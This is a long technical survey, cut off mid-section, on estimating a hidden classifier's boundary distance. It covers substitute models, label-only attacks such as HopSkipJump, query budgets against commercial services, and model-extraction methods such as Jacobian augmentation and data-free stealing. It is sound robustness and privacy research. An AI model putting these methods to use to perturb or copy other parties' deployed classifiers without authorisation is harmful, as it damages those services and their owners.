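# Estimating a black-box classifier's boundary distances with a substitute model

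## Boundary distance and the problem of a hidden model

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its boundary distance at an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the predicted class. Moderate noise won't alter the predicted class of a photograph with a large boundary distance, but if the distance is small, a change that no viewer would notice can be enough.

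Anyone with a neural network's weights, the numbers set during training, can estimate this distance quickly. However, many classifiers run behind an online service that returns only an answer. A common workaround is to train a second classifier on similar data, measure its distance, and use that as an estimate of the hidden classifier's distance. The hidden classifier is the *target*, and the second classifier is the *substitute*, which many papers call a "surrogate".

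Attackers want to know the boundary distance because it tells them how large a disturbance must be before the target fails. Privacy auditors can use it as a clue to whether a record belonged to the training data, since training inputs often lie further from the boundary than new ones do. Model owners who suspect copying can compare distances in their own model and a rival's. Before paying for a product, a buyer may also want to know how much disturbance it withstands.

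### Classifiers, boundaries and norms

A neural-network classifier computes one real number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which leaves their order unchanged. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, that moves it across this boundary.

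Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the distance as the solution of a minimisation. With $k_f(x)$ for the class that classifier $f$ predicts at input $x$, and $r$ for the perturbation,

$$D(f,x)=\min_r \|r\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad k_f(x+r)\neq k_f(x).$$

The bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of $r$. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel. A faint tint over a whole photograph has a tiny L-infinity norm but can have a sizeable L2 norm, so a boundary distance is meaningful only when the norm is specified.

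Suppose an image has two pixels, $x=(0.6,\,0.8)$, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The target's logit for class A is $3x_1+4x_2$, and its logit for class B is always 2. At $x$ the logits are 5 and 2, so softmax gives class A a probability of about 0.95. The boundary is the line $3x_1+4x_2=2$. Because this classifier is linear, the distance to the boundary can be computed exactly. The L2 distance is the gap between the logits divided by the length of the weight vector $(3,4)$, which is $3/5=0.6$. The L-infinity distance is the same gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is $3/7$, or about 0.43. To reach the boundary, the two pixels are darkened by 0.36 and 0.48 under L2, or by 0.43 each under L-infinity.

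Because deep networks are not linear, DeepFool approximates them repeatedly. At each step, it replaces the network with a linear classifier that matches it at the current point and moves to that classifier's boundary, stopping when the network's own prediction changes. The procedure is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors do not claim that it always finds the smallest perturbation. The size of the perturbation it returns is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the network's boundary, since a smaller one may also change the prediction.

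### The substitute's distance, the target's distance and the transfer distance

Searching every direction at once is hard, so much of the work on hidden models measures along one direction at a time. The directional distance is how far one must travel from $x$ along a fixed unit vector $u$ before the prediction changes:

$$D_u(f,x)=\inf\{\lambda>0 : k_f(x+\lambda u)\neq k_f(x)\}.$$

If the class never changes along that ray, the directional distance is infinite. In L2, the boundary distance is the smallest directional distance over all possible $u$. In the two-pixel example, darkening only the second pixel reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.75, but darkening only the first never reaches it because the pixel would have to go below black.

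To compare two models, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, took a direction from one model and measured both models along it. They call the absolute difference the inter-boundary distance:

$$|D_u(f_1,x)-D_u(f_2,x)|.$$

Their directions ran from $x$ towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test input of another class, and towards a random input that the model places in another class. The transfer distance, $D_{u_S}(T,x)$, is the target's directional distance along a direction computed on the substitute $S$, usually that of the smallest perturbation that changes $S$'s prediction. It is the length this perturbation must reach before the target's prediction changes too.

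Now give the two-pixel target a substitute whose logit for class A is $4x_1+3x_2$ and whose logit for class B is 2.3. The substitute's weights are a little wrong, as they would be after training on slightly different data. Its own boundary distance at $x$ is $2.5/5=0.5$. Its shortest path to the boundary runs along $(-0.8,\,-0.6)$, and the target's prediction changes along that path only after 0.625. So there are three different numbers for the same image:

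| Quantity | Value in L2 |
|---|---|
| Substitute's own boundary distance | 0.5 |
| Target's true boundary distance | 0.6 |
| Transfer distance | 0.625 |

The transfer distance can never be less than the target's true distance, because the true distance is the minimum over all directions and the transfer distance is measured along one of them. An attacker can therefore rely on a perturbation as large as the transfer distance being enough to reach the target's boundary. The substitute's own distance may be too small or too large, but once the substitute exists, the attacker can compute this distance without querying the target. Confirming the transfer distance requires queries.

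The inter-boundary distance along the substitute's direction is 0.125 here. A small value would show that the substitute's own distance is close to the transfer distance. Both could still be far from the true distance, because the target's boundary may be much closer in a direction that cannot be found from the substitute.

### Levels of access

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) groups attackers by what they can observe. An attacker who has the model's weights can use backpropagation to compute the gradient, the direction in input space along which a score changes fastest. Methods such as DeepFool then need only a few dozen passes through the network per image.

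With black-box access, one can see a classifier's outputs but not its weights or gradients. If the outputs include a probability for every class, one can still estimate the gradient numerically by shifting the input slightly in many directions and measuring how the probabilities change. The probabilities also show the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up, which can be used to estimate the distance to the boundary.

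With label-only access, also called the hard-label or decision-based setting, the classifier returns only the predicted class. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that numerical gradients fail in this setting because a small change to the input almost always produces the same label. The output is a step function that changes only at the boundary.

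Some services return something in between, such as only the few highest scores. In *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, Suya and Hong (2023) classify attacks by how detailed the feedback is, whether the attacker can send queries, and what other data the attacker holds. They also built the strongest attack to that date for services that return only the top scores, but it still did worse than the best label-only attacks, even though it had more information. The kind of access limits how good a measurement can be, but the quality achieved in practice also depends on how much effort researchers have put into methods for that kind of access.

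### Measuring the distance from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can still measure the target's boundary distance directly. Cheng and colleagues start by querying equally spaced points along a single ray until the label changes, which places the boundary between the last two points. They then narrow this interval by binary search, repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half across which the label changes. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it from 0.1 to about 0.0001.

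The initial coarse search is necessary because binary search alone works only within a small region, as *Sign-OPT* (2019) notes in a footnote. A long ray may cross the boundary several times, and halving a long interval can converge on a later crossing and overstate the distance.

One ray yields one directional distance. To approach the boundary distance, the search must also improve the direction. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), was the first label-only method to do so for deep networks on natural photographs. It starts from an image of random pixels that the target classifies differently from the original. At each step it moves sideways at random, keeping the same distance from the original, and then a little towards the original. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the new point; otherwise it returns to the previous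 one. If the boundary is roughly flat at the scale of the step, about half of the sideways moves should stay on the wrong side, so the attack takes smaller steps when the share is much lower.

Labels alone are enough to measure boundary distances well. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer network for the ImageNet photographs, the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, found a median squared perturbation per pixel value of $1.0\times10^{-7}$, against $0.75\times10^{-7}$ for DeepFool, which uses gradients. In some cases labels work better than gradients. Defensive distillation, a training method once proposed as a protection against attacks, flattens a network's gradients without moving its boundary much. Brendel and colleagues found that a simple gradient attack failed on distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack found perturbations of about the same size as on undistilled networks for handwritten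 digits and somewhat larger ones for small colour photographs. Cheng and colleagues also used labels to measure distances for gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no gradient.

Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump replaces the random walk with an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Each round starts from a misclassified point $x_t$ close to the boundary and proceeds as follows.

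1. Query $B$ points at a small distance $\delta$ from $x_t$ in random directions $u_b$. Score each point $\phi=+1$ if the target misclassifies it and $-1$ if it does not, and average the directions with these signs: $\hat g=\frac1B\sum_b \phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$. The result points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the misclassified region.
2. Step along $\hat g$. The first length to try is the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt t$, and one halves it until the target misclassifies the new point.
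3. Run a binary search on the straight line from the new point back to the original image, and stop just on the misclassified side.

At the nearest point of a smooth boundary, the line back to the original meets the boundary at a right angle, and successive rounds bring the search closer to that condition. Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised version with exact gradients converges to a point where the condition holds. That point may be only a local minimum, so the distance found is again an upper bound. For L-infinity distances, the method steps along the sign of each entry of $\hat g$ and clips each pixel when moving back toward the original, but is otherwise unchanged.

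### What direct measurement costs

This accuracy requires many queries. In 2017 the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million predictions per image to converge on ResNet-50, while DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. Brendel and colleagues point out that far fewer queries are enough to find a perturbation too faint to see, but measuring the distance itself requires the search to converge.

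HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries. Its direction estimate takes $100\sqrt t$ queries in round $t$, or about 11,000 over thirty rounds. The binary search adds relatively few. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the method to classifiers with random outputs, gives the search's stopping tolerance as $d^{-3/2}$ times the current distance, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each search takes about 26 halvings.

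Chen and colleagues compared the methods in 2019 on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, counting any wrong class as a success. The median L2 distances, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, were these:

| Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Ray search of Cheng and colleagues | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

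The measured distance in the HopSkipJump row falls more than tenfold as the number of queries grows, although the network and the photographs stay the same. It had still not settled after 25,000 queries. A distance from a label-only search is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the query budget, and two models are comparable only at equal budgets, even then with some caution.

Later methods need fewer queries, but still many. Sign-OPT turns the ray slightly and tests the point at the current distance, where one label is enough to tell whether the boundary is nearer or further along the new ray. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to such a search. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the network Inception-v4, the mean L2 distance was 24.24 after 4,000 queries and 9.30 after 10,000.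 Adding gradients from two substitute models reduced these distances to 4.41 and 3.05. The search therefore found a shorter distance in 4,000 queries with substitutes than in 10,000 without them, which means substitutes can save several thousand queries per image even when the distance is measured directly.

On a remote service, this many queries take time, cost money and risk detection. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote. At that rate, 1.2 million queries for a single image take about eleven hours, and 20,000 queries for each of 10,000 test images take about eleven weeks. Public platforms charge by the query, and an operator may treat a stream of near-identical images as fraud and block it. Boundary distances can also be harder to measure on a real service than on a laboratory network. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary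 Attack on two commercial models from the company Clarifai, a few perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet networks, but most were several orders of magnitude larger. Without the models' weights, they could not tell whether the boundary was further away or the search had stopped too early.

Once someone has trained a substitute, they can estimate further distances without querying the target. Training can itself use queries, as in the scheme of Papernot and colleagues, who had the target label the substitute's training inputs, but those queries are made only once, however many inputs are measured afterwards. Doubts about this approach date back to at least 2018, when Cheng and colleagues wrote that attacks using a substitute usually needed much larger distortions than direct attacks and succeeded less often.

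## Training a substitute model

Training a substitute requires choosing its inputs, how to label them, an architecture and when to stop. A distance measured on the substitute is a good estimate only if these choices put its boundary close to the target's. Researchers developed most existing methods to copy a model's predictions or make it misclassify inputs, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well a substitute estimates distances.

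### Synthetic inputs labelled by the target

The earliest substitutes needed a large training set that the attacker had collected and labelled independently. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed that requirement by starting from about a hundred inputs, synthesising the rest, and having the target label all of them. When they used Gaussian noise to select the points, the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble the images the target was built for.

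Their alternative is Jacobian-based augmentation. The Jacobian $J_F(x)$ of a substitute $F$ is the table of derivatives of each class's output with respect to each component of the input. For each input $x$, they take the row belonging to $\tilde O(x)$, the class that the target assigned to $x$, keep only the sign of each entry, and move $x$ by a step $\lambda$ in that direction. If $S_\rho$ is the training set in round $\rho$, the next one is

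$$S_{\rho+1}=\{x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]) : x\in S_\rho\}\cup S_\rho.$$

The whole loop runs as follows.

1. Collect a small set $S_0$ of representative inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Query the target for the label of every input that does not have one yet.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on the labelled set.
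5. Apply the formula, which doubles the set, and return to step 3.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the target labels the image $(0.6,\,0.8)$ as class A, and the substitute's output for A rises with both pixels. A step of $\lambda=0.1$ therefore adds the image $(0.7,\,0.9)$. The gap between the substitute's logits grows from 2.5 to 3.2, so the new image is further from the substitute's boundary. A step of $\lambda=-0.1$ adds $(0.5,\,0.7)$, where the gap is 1.8.

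Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds helps. After nine rounds on handwritten digits, a neural-network substitute matched 89.28% of a neural-network target's test labels, against 78.01% with a fixed sign. Their explanation is that repeated steps in one direction push points out of the valid pixel range, which requires clipping them. The example suggests that negative steps also help by putting queries closer to the boundary, where a label narrows down the boundary's position more.

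The set doubles each round, so $n$ initial inputs require $n\cdot 2^\rho$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first $\sigma$ rounds and then augment only $\kappa$ randomly chosen inputs per round, for a total of $n\cdot2^\sigma+\kappa(\rho-\sigma)$ queries. With $n=100$, $\sigma=3$ and $\kappa=400$, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. The substitute with both refinements matched 82.90% of the labels, fewer than with sign-switching alone but more than with the original loop. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), used the same refinements.

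In 2016 they tried the loop on three commercial services, each of which had trained a digit classifier for them without disclosing its weights. The first, from the company MetaMind, was 94.97% accurate. Starting from 150 test images, the substitute reached an accuracy of only 81.20% after six rounds, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the digits that they perturbed with its help. Starting from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, the figures were 67.00% and 78.72%. Against Amazon's and Google's services, they used both a neural network and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, as substitutes. The target misclassified these percentages of the perturbed digits:

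| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

These success rates are high, but the perturbations were large, at 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When the target classifies a digit correctly but misclassifies the perturbed version, this shows only that the original digit's L-infinity distance to the boundary is at most 0.3, and the true distance could be a tenth of that.

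### Real images and generated ones

An attacker with many real images of the right kind can use them even without labels. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) queried a target for the labels of a few images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then trained a substitute on these images and on the remaining photographs, whose labels were guessed. With 250 queries, the substitute agreed with the target on 88.8% of test images. A substitute trained only on the labelled images reached 87.4% with 4,000 queries, 16 times as many.

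If no suitable images are available, a second network, called a generator, can produce them from random noise. In data-free extraction, the generator learns to produce inputs on which the target and the substitute disagree, while the substitute learns to match the target on those inputs. Without the target's gradients, an attacker cannot train the generator by backpropagation through the target. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) describes two alternatives. Many methods use the substitute's gradients instead, and one trains several substitutes and looks for inputs on which they disagree with each other. The generated images can shift during training, which makes the substitute's accuracy rise and fall. The paper introduces a method intended to keep accuracy steady. Steady accuracy matters to an attacker without test data, who cannot easily tell when to stop training.

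Label-only access makes extraction harder still. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, consider it the more realistic case because many services return only the top label. They distinguish methods that use proxy data (real images from another source) from methods that use no real data. The substitute can perform poorly if the proxy data differ too much from the target's training data, while early methods without real data needed many queries.

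Later attacks use far fewer queries. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) reported better results than its best predecessor with one five-hundredth of the queries, and attributed much of the substitute's even accuracy across classes to a loss term that keeps the generated images varied. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) generates its images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The attack queries the target once per image for the top label, with a budget of 5,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and between 30 and 1,000 for several small subsets of ImageNet. Studies of these attacks usually measure the substitute's accuracy, which does not show how far the substitute's boundary is from any given image.

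Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, train a generator to turn random noise and a class label into an image near that class's boundary. The training also favours images that look real and are spread across the class's borders with all the other classes. They measure how near an image is to the boundary by its log-margin, which is the log-probability of the given class minus the highest log-probability among the other classes. It is zero where the given class ties with the most probable other class. They compute the log-margin on an ordinary substitute trained to copy the target's outputs, so the generator can inherit that substitute's errors about where the boundary lies.

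To attack an image, Moraffah and Liu search the generator's outputs for the nearest image of any other class. The distance to that image could serve as an estimate of the boundary distance, but they measure only how often the attack succeeds within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10 with label-only access, it succeeded on about 89% of 1,000 test images for each of three targets. With the same budget of a million queries, the success rate for Papernot and colleagues' augmentation was between 18.5% and 33.6%. An ordinary substitute trained on the generator's images reached 75.7%, so most of the improvement seems to come from better training inputs rather than from the new way of attacking. The log-margin term made the largest single difference to the generator, raising the success rate on one target from 58.1% to 82.2%.

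Concentrating the inputs near the boundary evidently helps, but a million queries would also be enough for HopSkipJump to measure the target's distance directly at 50 images, at 20,000 queries per image. Training a substitute with that many queries is worthwhile only if one wants distances for many more than 50 images.

### Accuracy, fidelity and the source of labels

The inputs also need labels. One can use the labels that came with the data, the target's predicted classes, or the target's scores if the service returns them. Which is best depends on what the substitute is for, and Jagielski and colleagues separate two aims. Accuracy is how often the substitute predicts the true class. Fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the target, right or wrong. For a substitute $S$, a target $T$ and inputs drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$, the fidelity of the predicted labels is

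$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[k_S(x)=k_T(x)\right].$$

Estimating the target's boundary distances requires a substitute with high fidelity, meaning one that matches the target's predictions even when they are wrong, because those mistakes also reflect where the target's boundary lies. A substitute that corrects them is more accurate but has lower fidelity.

On ordinary data, the source of the labels makes little difference. Jagielski and colleagues targeted a network trained on a billion Instagram images and trained substitutes on ImageNet, using either ImageNet's own labels or the target's scores. Using the scores raised fidelity by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, on a lenient measure based on a model's five highest-ranked classes. Training on all of ImageNet rather than a tenth of it raised fidelity by about ten points with either kind of label.

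Training a substitute on the target's scores isn't clearly better than training it on the target's labels alone. In Moraffah and Liu's experiments, a standard gradient attack on an ordinary substitute succeeded on 73.9% of CIFAR-10 images when the substitute was trained on scores and 75.7% when it was trained on labels.

A substitute doesn't have to be trained on the target's outputs. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, used publicly available ImageNet networks as substitutes without further training. They followed the substitute's gradient, checked each step against the target's scores, and tried random combinations of the substitute's class gradients when the gradient failed. With a single substitute, ResNet-152, they fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of images with a median of six queries. Using the gradient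 alone, they succeeded on 58.55% of images with one substitute and 98.65% with four.

These networks must have learned similar functions, as Lord and colleagues argue. But they allowed large perturbations, with an L2 norm of up to about 12 when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. On a comparable network, the median distance HopSkipJump found after 20,000 queries was 0.84. An attack can therefore succeed easily under this limit even if the substitute's distances are wrong by a factor of ten.

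Fidelity depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it. To find the highest fidelity an attacker could reach, Jagielski and colleagues imagined one with every advantage, including the target's exact training inputs. They repeatedly trained models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, varying only the random elements of training, such as initial weights and data order. They compared the models' predictions on test images, adversarial examples computed from the target, and uniformly random inputs.

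| Inputs | Agreement with different random seeds | Agreement with the same seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Uniformly random inputs | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Even with the same seeds, small variations in the graphics processor's calculations produced different models. The middle row matters most for boundary distance, because adversarial examples are inputs pushed towards or across the boundary. The models disagreed on about a third of them. A fidelity of 93% on test images is therefore weak evidence that the models agree near the boundary, the region that determines the distance.

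A substitute can match the target on every data point and still give very different boundary distances. Suppose the data consist of two points, 0 and 1, which belong to different classes. The target's boundary is at 0.1 and the substitute's is at 0.9. Both models label both points correctly, so accuracy and fidelity on the data are perfect. But the boundary distance at 0 is 0.1 for the target and 0.9 for the substitute. On inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two models agree only 20% of the time.

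More labels would help locate the target's boundary. In one dimension, a binary search finds the boundary with a few queries, but an image has thousands of dimensions, and the boundary is a surface that bends between the queried points.

### Measured distances as labels

To estimate distance, one can measure it at the training inputs and train the substitute to predict it. In the example, a single measurement at 0 would give the exact distance, 0.1. Jiménez and Pujol (2026) developed this idea in *Smoothing the Black-Box* for owners who want to replace an old model whose weights and training data they no longer have. Jiménez and Pujol assume that queries are permitted and cheap, and that the target returns only one of two labels, $-1$ or $+1$.

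For each synthetic input $s$, they estimate the target's boundary distance $\xi(s)$. Multiplying it by the target's label $f(s)$ gives a signed distance, which is positive on one side of the boundary, negative on the other and zero on the boundary. They also introduce an exponent $\alpha$, so that the value the substitute learns to predict is

$$\ell_\alpha(s)=f(s)\,\xi(s)^\alpha.$$

The substitute is fitted to the label when $\alpha=0$ and to the signed distance when $\alpha=1$. In the example, let the target's boundary be at 0.1, with label $-1$ at the point 0 and $+1$ at the point 1. With $\alpha=0$, a substitute that fits a straight line through the values $-1$ and $+1$ puts the boundary at 0.5. With $\alpha=1$, the values are $-0.1$ and $+0.9$, and the line crosses zero at 0.1, matching the target's boundary. With $\alpha=0.5$, it crosses zero at 0.25.

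Real boundaries are not this simple, but signed distances have a general advantage: they do not jump. Two points on either side of the boundary can be as close together as one likes and still have labels that differ by 2. Their distances to the boundary, however, can be no larger than the gap $d(x,y)$ between them, since each point is an example of the class opposite to the other. Jiménez and Pujol extend this argument to all pairs of points and prove that

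$$|\ell_\alpha(x)-\ell_\alpha(y)|\le 2\,d(x,y)^\alpha \quad\text{for } 0<\alpha\le1.$$

For $\alpha\ge1$ the bound is $2\alpha D^{\alpha-1}d(x,y)$, where $D$ is the largest distance in the region. A larger exponent gives less weight to small irregularities in the target's boundary, so the substitute tends to smooth them out. This smoothing is useful if the irregularities come from overfitting, but not if one wants the target's exact distances.

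Two algorithms estimate $\xi$ using only labels. The individual algorithm handles one input at a time. It labels a cloud of $m$ random points around the input and moves to the nearest one with a different label. It repeats this from each new point with a smaller cloud, moving back and forth across the boundary, then records the distance from the original input to the last point. For $n$ inputs and $i$ iterations, this takes $n(im+1)$ queries.

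The grouped algorithm shares queries between neighbouring inputs. It labels a small inner cloud of $n_{\text{in}}$ points and a larger outer cloud of $n_{\text{out}}$ points around each of $n_c$ centres. It then estimates each inner point's boundary distance as the distance to the nearest outer point with a different label. This takes $n_c(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ queries. For 1,000 distances with clouds of 100 points, the individual algorithm needs 501,000 queries over five iterations, while the grouped algorithm needs 11,000 if each centre has ten inner points.

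The grouped algorithm is cruder because it checks only a finite number of outer points, so it can miss the closest part of the boundary and overestimate the distance. If no outer point has a different label, the algorithm records the radius of the outer cloud, so the substitute's training data includes no distances greater than that radius.

Jiménez and Pujol tested the method on three artificial two-dimensional datasets and three real ones with 7, 30 and 60 features. The targets were random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, and the substitutes were gradient-boosted trees and neural networks of three sizes. They allowed up to a million synthetic points and 240 seconds. Within these limits, the grouped algorithm produced better substitutes than the individual one, and training on signed distances instead of plain labels generally improved fidelity when training points were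 scarce.

With the full budget, the advantage in fidelity disappeared. On average, neural networks trained on signed distances with $\alpha=1$ disagreed with the target 4% to 8% more often, in relative terms, than networks trained on labels, although they made 7% to 17% fewer mistakes on real test data. On all three real datasets, plain labels gave the highest fidelity for every combination of target and substitute. With the best exponent in each case, the networks disagreed with the target 2% to 4% less often than label-trained networks and made 12% to 20% fewer mistakes. These last figures are somewhat optimistic, because someone without test data cannot know which exponent gives the best accuracy. Disagreement for gradient-boosted substitutes rose by 60% with $\alpha=1$ and by 14% even with the best exponent, probably because they fit smooth functions poorly.

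A substitute trained this way outputs a distance directly, without any search for a perturbation. Jiménez and Pujol compared these outputs with fresh estimates from the individual algorithm, which they treated as the truth. The mean absolute errors, averaged over all targets and substitutes, were these:

| Dataset | Dimensions | Trained with the individual algorithm | Trained with the grouped algorithm |
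|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping Gaussians | 2 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Two spirals | 2 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Irregular blobs | 2 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Rice varieties | 7 | 0.083 | 0.152 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.283 | 0.296 |
| Sonar, mines or rocks | 60 | 0.499 | 0.443 |

The errors are small in two dimensions and more than ten times larger in sixty. Some of the increase may only reflect scale, since points tend to lie further apart in more dimensions. The reference values also become less reliable, because a random cloud of points in sixty dimensions is unlikely to include the shortest route to the boundary. The table therefore compares the results with estimates, and the error against the true distance is unknown.

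It is also unknown whether the method would work for images. Jiménez and Pujol tested only synthetic and tabular data with at most 60 values per example, whereas a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Their formulation covers only two classes, so a target with more would have to be split into several two-class problems. A better search could replace the random clouds, but using HopSkipJump to estimate distances for just 1,000 training images, at 20,000 queries each, would take 20 million queries. For image classifiers, it is still more practical to train the substitute on the target's labels or scores and then search for the substitute's boundary.

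### Architecture and stopping point

Papernot and colleagues allow any architecture for the substitute as long as the model is differentiable, so that its Jacobian exists. The target doesn't have to be differentiable, although their substitutes copied a decision tree much less well than other targets. On handwritten digits, they compared a substitute that had the target's architecture with eight that had other architectures, and concluded that the choice had a limited effect.

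Their results support this only for large perturbations. At 0.4 per pixel, the target misclassified 75.74% of the images perturbed using a substitute with the matching architecture, and between 43.48% and 65.95% of those perturbed using the others. The largest drop came from removing all convolutional layers, which process small patches of an image. With even larger perturbations, the rates for the other architectures levelled off at 72% to 80%. Boundary distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label, so a mismatch in architecture probably matters more for estimating distance than for these attacks. The training method also matters, for instance whether it makes the substitute mildly robust or leads to a flat minimum of the loss.

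A substitute's model family can matter more than its size. Amazon's service used logistic regression, and after 800 queries the logistic-regression model was the better of the two substitutes against it. It also needed less computation and stopped improving after three rounds. When the target's family is unknown, Papernot and colleagues suggest training several kinds of substitute and keeping the one that works best, but testing them on the target requires further queries.

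Papernot and colleagues advise ending the loop once the substitute's accuracy levels off, because further rounds hardly improve the attack. Extra rounds raised the success rate by 3% to 9% for perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, but lowered it by less than 1% for perturbations of 0.4 or more. Someone estimating distances may therefore have reason to continue after an attacker would stop.

Test accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training the substitute. On traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced perturbations that fooled the target at least as often as those from two substitutes with 71.42% accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker who wants adversarial examples would care about fidelity on perturbed data rather than ordinary data, and the same applies to estimating boundary distances. One could reserve some queries for inputs near the substitute's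 boundary and stop when agreement with the target there no longer improves. Another option is to check whether the perturbations also fool a held-out model, which requires no queries to the target.

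## From log-margin to smallest perturbation

Anyone who trains a substitute knows its weights, so they can measure its boundary distance with gradients instead of thousands of queries. Most methods start from the log-margin, which Moraffah and Liu used to keep generated images near the boundary. The log-margin measures how far the correct class is ahead of the runner-up in units of the network's outputs, while boundary distance is a length in image space. Converting the log-margin to a distance requires a division, and getting an accurate answer usually requires a search as well.

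### The log-margin equals the logit margin

Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ for its probability and $y$ for the correct class. The log-margin at an input $x$ is

$$m(x)=\log p_y-\max_{j\neq y}\log p_j.$$

It is positive where the network classifies $x$ correctly, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. Softmax sets $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, so

$$\log p_i=z_i-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

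The last term, the normaliser, is the same for every class. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels it:

$$m(x)=z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j.$$

In the two-pixel example, the target's logits are 5 and 2. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.953 and 0.047, and the logarithm of their ratio is 3, which equals the gap between the logits. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same identity using cross-entropy, the usual training loss. One loss pushes the image away from the correct class, and another pulls it towards the strongest rival. Their sum is the logit margin, because the two normalisers cancel.

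A service that returns every class's probability also reveals the differences between its logits, since $z_i-z_j=\log(p_i/p_j)$. It hides only a constant added to every logit, which has no effect on the prediction or the boundary.

These differences can also serve as regression targets for a substitute. For each training input, one subtracts the average log-probability from each class's log-probability, then fits the substitute's logits, centred in the same way, by squared error. When Moraffah and Liu had access to scores, they fitted the probabilities by squared error. Fitting probabilities loses information about confident predictions. If a two-class target gives the correct class 0.9999 and the substitute gives it 0.999, the squared error is under two millionths, although the log-margins are 9.2 and 6.9. Near the boundary, the probabilities are moderate, so the choice between fitting probabilities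 and fitting log-probabilities matters less.

### What rounding and truncation destroy

Rounding causes the largest errors in the log-margin far from the boundary. Suppose a service reports probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08, rounded to two decimals. These give a log-margin of 2.42, and the true value must lie between 2.35 and 2.49. For a more confident prediction, the runner-up's probability can round to zero. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Logit Margin Matters* that with two classes and a logit margin of 20, the runner-up's probability is about two in a billion. Even a service that reports six decimals would round this to zero, which makes the computed log-margin infinite. With four decimals, a reported 0.0001 could correspond to any log-margin between 8.8 and 9.9, and all larger log-margins give a reported probability of zero.

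Truncation leaves some classes out of the service's response. The two highest probabilities are enough to compute the log-margin of a correct prediction, but they don't show how far behind the other classes are. If the service returns only the highest of 1,000 probabilities, and it is 0.90, the second-highest could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.10, which puts the log-margin between 2.2 and 9.1. Label-only access reveals only the log-margin's sign.

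### The margin loss

The logit margin became a standard attack objective after Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested seven candidates in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They wanted the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that makes a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class $t$. Because gradient descent cannot work on labels directly, they minimised a sum of two terms:

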